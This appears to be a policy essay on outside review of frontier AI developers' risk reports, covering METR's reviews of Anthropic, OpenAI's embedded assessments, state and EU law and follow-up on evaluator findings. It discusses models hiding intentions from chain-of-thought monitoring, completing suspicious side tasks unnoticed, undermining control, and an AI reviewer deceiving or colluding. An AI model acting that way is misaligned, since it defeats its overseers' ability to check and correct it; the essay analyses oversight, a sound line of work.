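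METR has made the best-documented attempts to check a developer's reasoning. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of its pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR replied with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm each one.

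Part of the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and their absence from its reasoning then becomes poor evidence that it has none. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the published report could not have caught this mistake.

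METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that employee's account. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between successive models, so the review tested the company's reasoning well but could do little to check its facts.

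METR has since reviewed two more of Anthropic's arguments in the same way:

| Review | Private material | Anthropic's control over publication | Issues removed after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | Unredacted report, an internal critique, checklist answers, one interview | Check for confidential information; no changes | Total fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 |
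| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report, an internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto; one minor issue reworded | 2 significant, 6 minor |
| Automated research (May 2026) | Staff survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review, monitoring results | Redaction and a general veto; neither used | 1 significant, 1 minor |

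For the pilot, METR published how many issues the earlier draft of its review had contained, but readers of the final version cannot see what they were. In 2026 METR began publishing two versions of each review, one of the report it originally received and one that accounts for Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers. Publishing both is an improvement because anyone can compare them and see which objections Anthropic met.

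The private exchanges revealed problems that readers of the Opus 4.6 report would not have known about. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic's automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 percent of the tasks. Anthropic had checked these by hand, and they seemed no worse than the rest. Anthropic also told METR about methodological faults in a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. The faults meant the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was slightly reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

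METR dropped some of its objections because Anthropic answered them privately. If an answer is left out of the public report, readers have to trust METR's view that it was good enough, but they are still better off than if nobody outside the company had raised the objection.

Anthropic's veto over the two 2026 reviews was a more serious limit. METR had to submit its criticisms of the automated-research argument, including those of the staff survey, to Anthropic, which could have blocked the whole document. Anthropic did not use the veto, and it had allowed METR to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. But they would not have known what was in it, and a reviewer who expects to work with the company again may soften a criticism without being asked. METR wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

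METR had already obtained better terms for a different pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early 2026. The resulting industry-wide report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk of AI agents operating inside companies without permission, and the companies had no right to approve it. However, METR did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

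The reviews clearly changed what Anthropic wrote. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* says that its core team largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers, though the team did not endorse every concern and thought more time might have resolved some disagreements. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three cases, and none of the reviews records a change to a release decision. METR finished its first review of Opus 4.6 weeks after the model's public release, so the reviewers could hardly have changed that decision.

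### Working inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as employee-like and intended to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on more limited terms.

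This kind of access could reveal problems that no report mentions, such as the missing classifiers on the contractors' platforms, but the public may still not see the evidence. Anthropic said its extensive redactions from METR's assessment of research acceleration were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

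Anthropic's reason is fair, but the best evidence that AI is speeding up research will often show how to speed it up, so the public will probably see the least evidence for the most important findings. A second group of evaluators with the same access could help by privately checking METR's interpretation and publishing whether they agree.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which studies scheming), Transluce (which builds tools for overseeing AI) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the scope of the work, conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

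Apollo Research has the broader of the two assignments whose length is public. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. With that right, Apollo can at least tell readers which questions it could not pursue. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

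A fixed scope makes the work manageable, but OpenAI and the assessor must guess correctly where the problems are. An assessor who has agreed to review tests for deception has little reason to check whether the filters cover every customer. The assessment may also take too long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached the Critical level, so a six-week assessment that began with the announcement would have ended after the release.

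Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible and hoped the pilot would lead to the fuller access Altman had described.

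### A review that depends on the judgment under review

All these reviews happened because the companies agreed to them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the published risk report is "significantly redacted" and Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with it.

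Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets the redaction condition. As a sensible safeguard, the chief executive cannot overrule the Trust if it thinks a report is too heavily redacted to assess.

But the threshold condition is circular. Whether a model has crossed the threshold is one of the hardest judgments in the report and one an outside reviewer would most want to test. Yet the reviewer is guaranteed a role only after Anthropic has decided that the model has crossed it. Suppose ten future models cross the threshold, Anthropic recognises seven of them, and all the reports are significantly redacted. The rule would not require a review of the three models that Anthropic misjudged, only of the other seven.

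The August ruling that progress had not doubled was a close call. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic expressed less certainty than in the public one. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

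That indicator would have reached two if it had been 1.5 percent higher. The right to an outside check should not depend on such a small difference in such an uncertain estimate. Anthropic did invite METR to review the August report, which is how the difference between the versions became public. The circular rule therefore did no harm in this case, but it would not have protected the public if Anthropic had been less willing to invite a review.

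The compulsory review also has better terms than METR had in May. Reviewers would see the whole report, apart from redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. The Trust would have to approve the reviewers, who could not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers would judge the redactions as well as the argument, and could publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. If Anthropic wrongly rules that a model is below the threshold, the public is no longer guaranteed any of these protections.

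Even this review would usually come too late to affect the original decision. Anthropic normally sends the report to the board and the Trust after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. It shares the report with reviewers within a week of doing so, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

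Anthropic could reduce the circularity fairly easily. It could require a review whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did when classifying Astra. It could instead set a lower threshold for review, such as an acceleration of 1.5. The policy already suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for less demanding safeguards. Or it could have every report reviewed, whatever the conclusion. METR's review of the automated-research section took 52 days from its official start to the final drafts, and Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so a reviewer could keep up.

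### The Trust and the staff

Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of any risk report. The Trust can use this power to get around the circular rule, provided it knows when a review is needed. Trustees get regular briefings on model training and test results, and receive the full report with the internal feedback on it, but the briefings come from Anthropic. They can also request a private review, which would inform them but not the public. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. Because METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, the Trust's decision is weak evidence of whether it would challenge the company.

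Until July, Anthropic was supposed to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Now it only has to show that version to a group of at least 200, and the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because of its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

Two hundred readers are a weak check if few of them know enough to notice a particular flaw. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of noticing it and speaking up, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87 percent. But perhaps only five know enough about weapons testing or research automation to notice it, which would lower the chance to about 5 percent. Anthropic could raise the chance by asking named specialists to look for faults in specific claims. Its internal reviewers already do something similar, and their feedback goes to the board and the Trust along with the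 decision.

Anthropic employees can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

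Anthropic's channel for staff to report noncompliance suits breaches of procedure better than disputes about judgment. If Anthropic published a report without the required approvals, an employee could point to the rule it had broken. It is less clear which rule an employee could cite if they thought the staff survey was too crude to support a "very low" rating, because the policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's yearly outside review has the same limit, since the policy confines it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports of noncompliance concerning sabotage risk, but this is weak evidence that nobody disagreed with the argument.

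A dissent channel for judgments would let an employee who disagreed with a rating write a short objection, which Anthropic would have to send to the Trust and to any outside reviewer. Anthropic could reject the objection, but it would have to give a reason.

### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic also had Claude review the August report. Claude's review disclosed a disagreement among senior staff, the sort of information that official summaries tend to omit. An AI reviewer also has no career to protect, and it can read every page, check every cross-reference and recalculate every figure.

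Claude is not independent, though. Anthropic trains it, chooses what it reads and writes its instructions, so it would fail the policy's test for an external reviewer. It probably also shares some of the company's blind spots.

The problem is worse because Claude was reviewing an argument that Claude models are unlikely to deceive their makers. If the argument is right, the review is probably honest but adds only a little reassurance, and if it is wrong, the review might be part of the deception. Anthropic warns of a version of this danger in its policy. It says that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and developers would need to consider whether AI had manipulated the key evidence.

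METR recommended that important reviews use several different language models, to reduce the risk of collusion or missed flaws, and that people check the models' judgments. If two models each miss 30 percent of flaws and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 percent. Models trained on similar text will often miss the same flaws, so the real figure would be higher. Anthropic could measure Claude's usefulness by planting errors in a draft and counting how many Claude finds, and it could publish the instructions it gives Claude.

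### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. If they redact a document, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years.

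None of this requires a developer to let an outsider test its reasoning. The developer can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A contestable judgment, such as Alder's decision to exclude nine challenges, would probably be exempt.

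The law protects whistleblowers even if the company has followed its own framework. Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks can go to the state attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

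New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts some power over the decision to release a model. Amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

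The European Union comes closest to combining all three kinds of check. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under the Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how the company made the decision and whether outsiders contributed.

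Those requirements cover several fields of a good judgment record, but the AI Office reads the record, while the public gets at most a summary. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

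The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code asks for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what this means. They warn that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. A company could therefore meet the requirement with an evaluation too shallow to challenge its conclusion, unless the AI Office insisted on more.

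### Do companies respond?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happens after outsiders find a problem. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. They then searched for public evidence that anyone had acted on those 211 findings.

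Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

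Companies may have addressed some of the 86 percent of problems they appear to have ignored. A developer might fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers' attention to it, or fix it in the next model without mentioning who found it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 57 percent of the 179. The researchers also made their own judgment calls about which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. The study is still strong evidence that an evaluator who reports a serious problem usually cannot tell from public documents whether the company fixed it.

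Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent. For example, a company might have to answer each serious finding within 30 days by fixing it, disputing it or explaining why it accepts the risk. The evaluator would then check any fix. If publishing the details would be dangerous, the public version could omit the method but still record the company's answer.

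### How to tell whether a challenge worked

The clearest evidence that outside review had affected a company's decision would be a published disagreement, followed by a changed decision and a statement from the company that the disagreement was the reason. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, the same month METR published its doubts about the August ruling, but the timing alone doesn't show that the review contributed to the pause. The company was already worried about the pace of AI development, and internal records from before and after METR's review would be needed to show whether it affected the decision.

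A public register could collect such cases. Each entry would give the ruling, the reviewer's objection, the company's answer and any change to a rating, safeguard or release date. Recording which side later evidence supported would be more useful than aiming for a high rate of reversals, because a company that makes good decisions will rarely need to reverse one. If reviewers turn out to be right in most of the disputes they lose, companies are dismissing them too easily.

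A company could also estimate how many flaws its reviewers missed by having two teams review the same report separately. Suppose Anthropic's internal team finds 20 genuine flaws and METR finds 15, ten of which are on both lists. METR has found half of the flaws that the internal team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there were about 30 in total. The two teams together found 25, so about five remain. The true number remaining is likely to be higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other.
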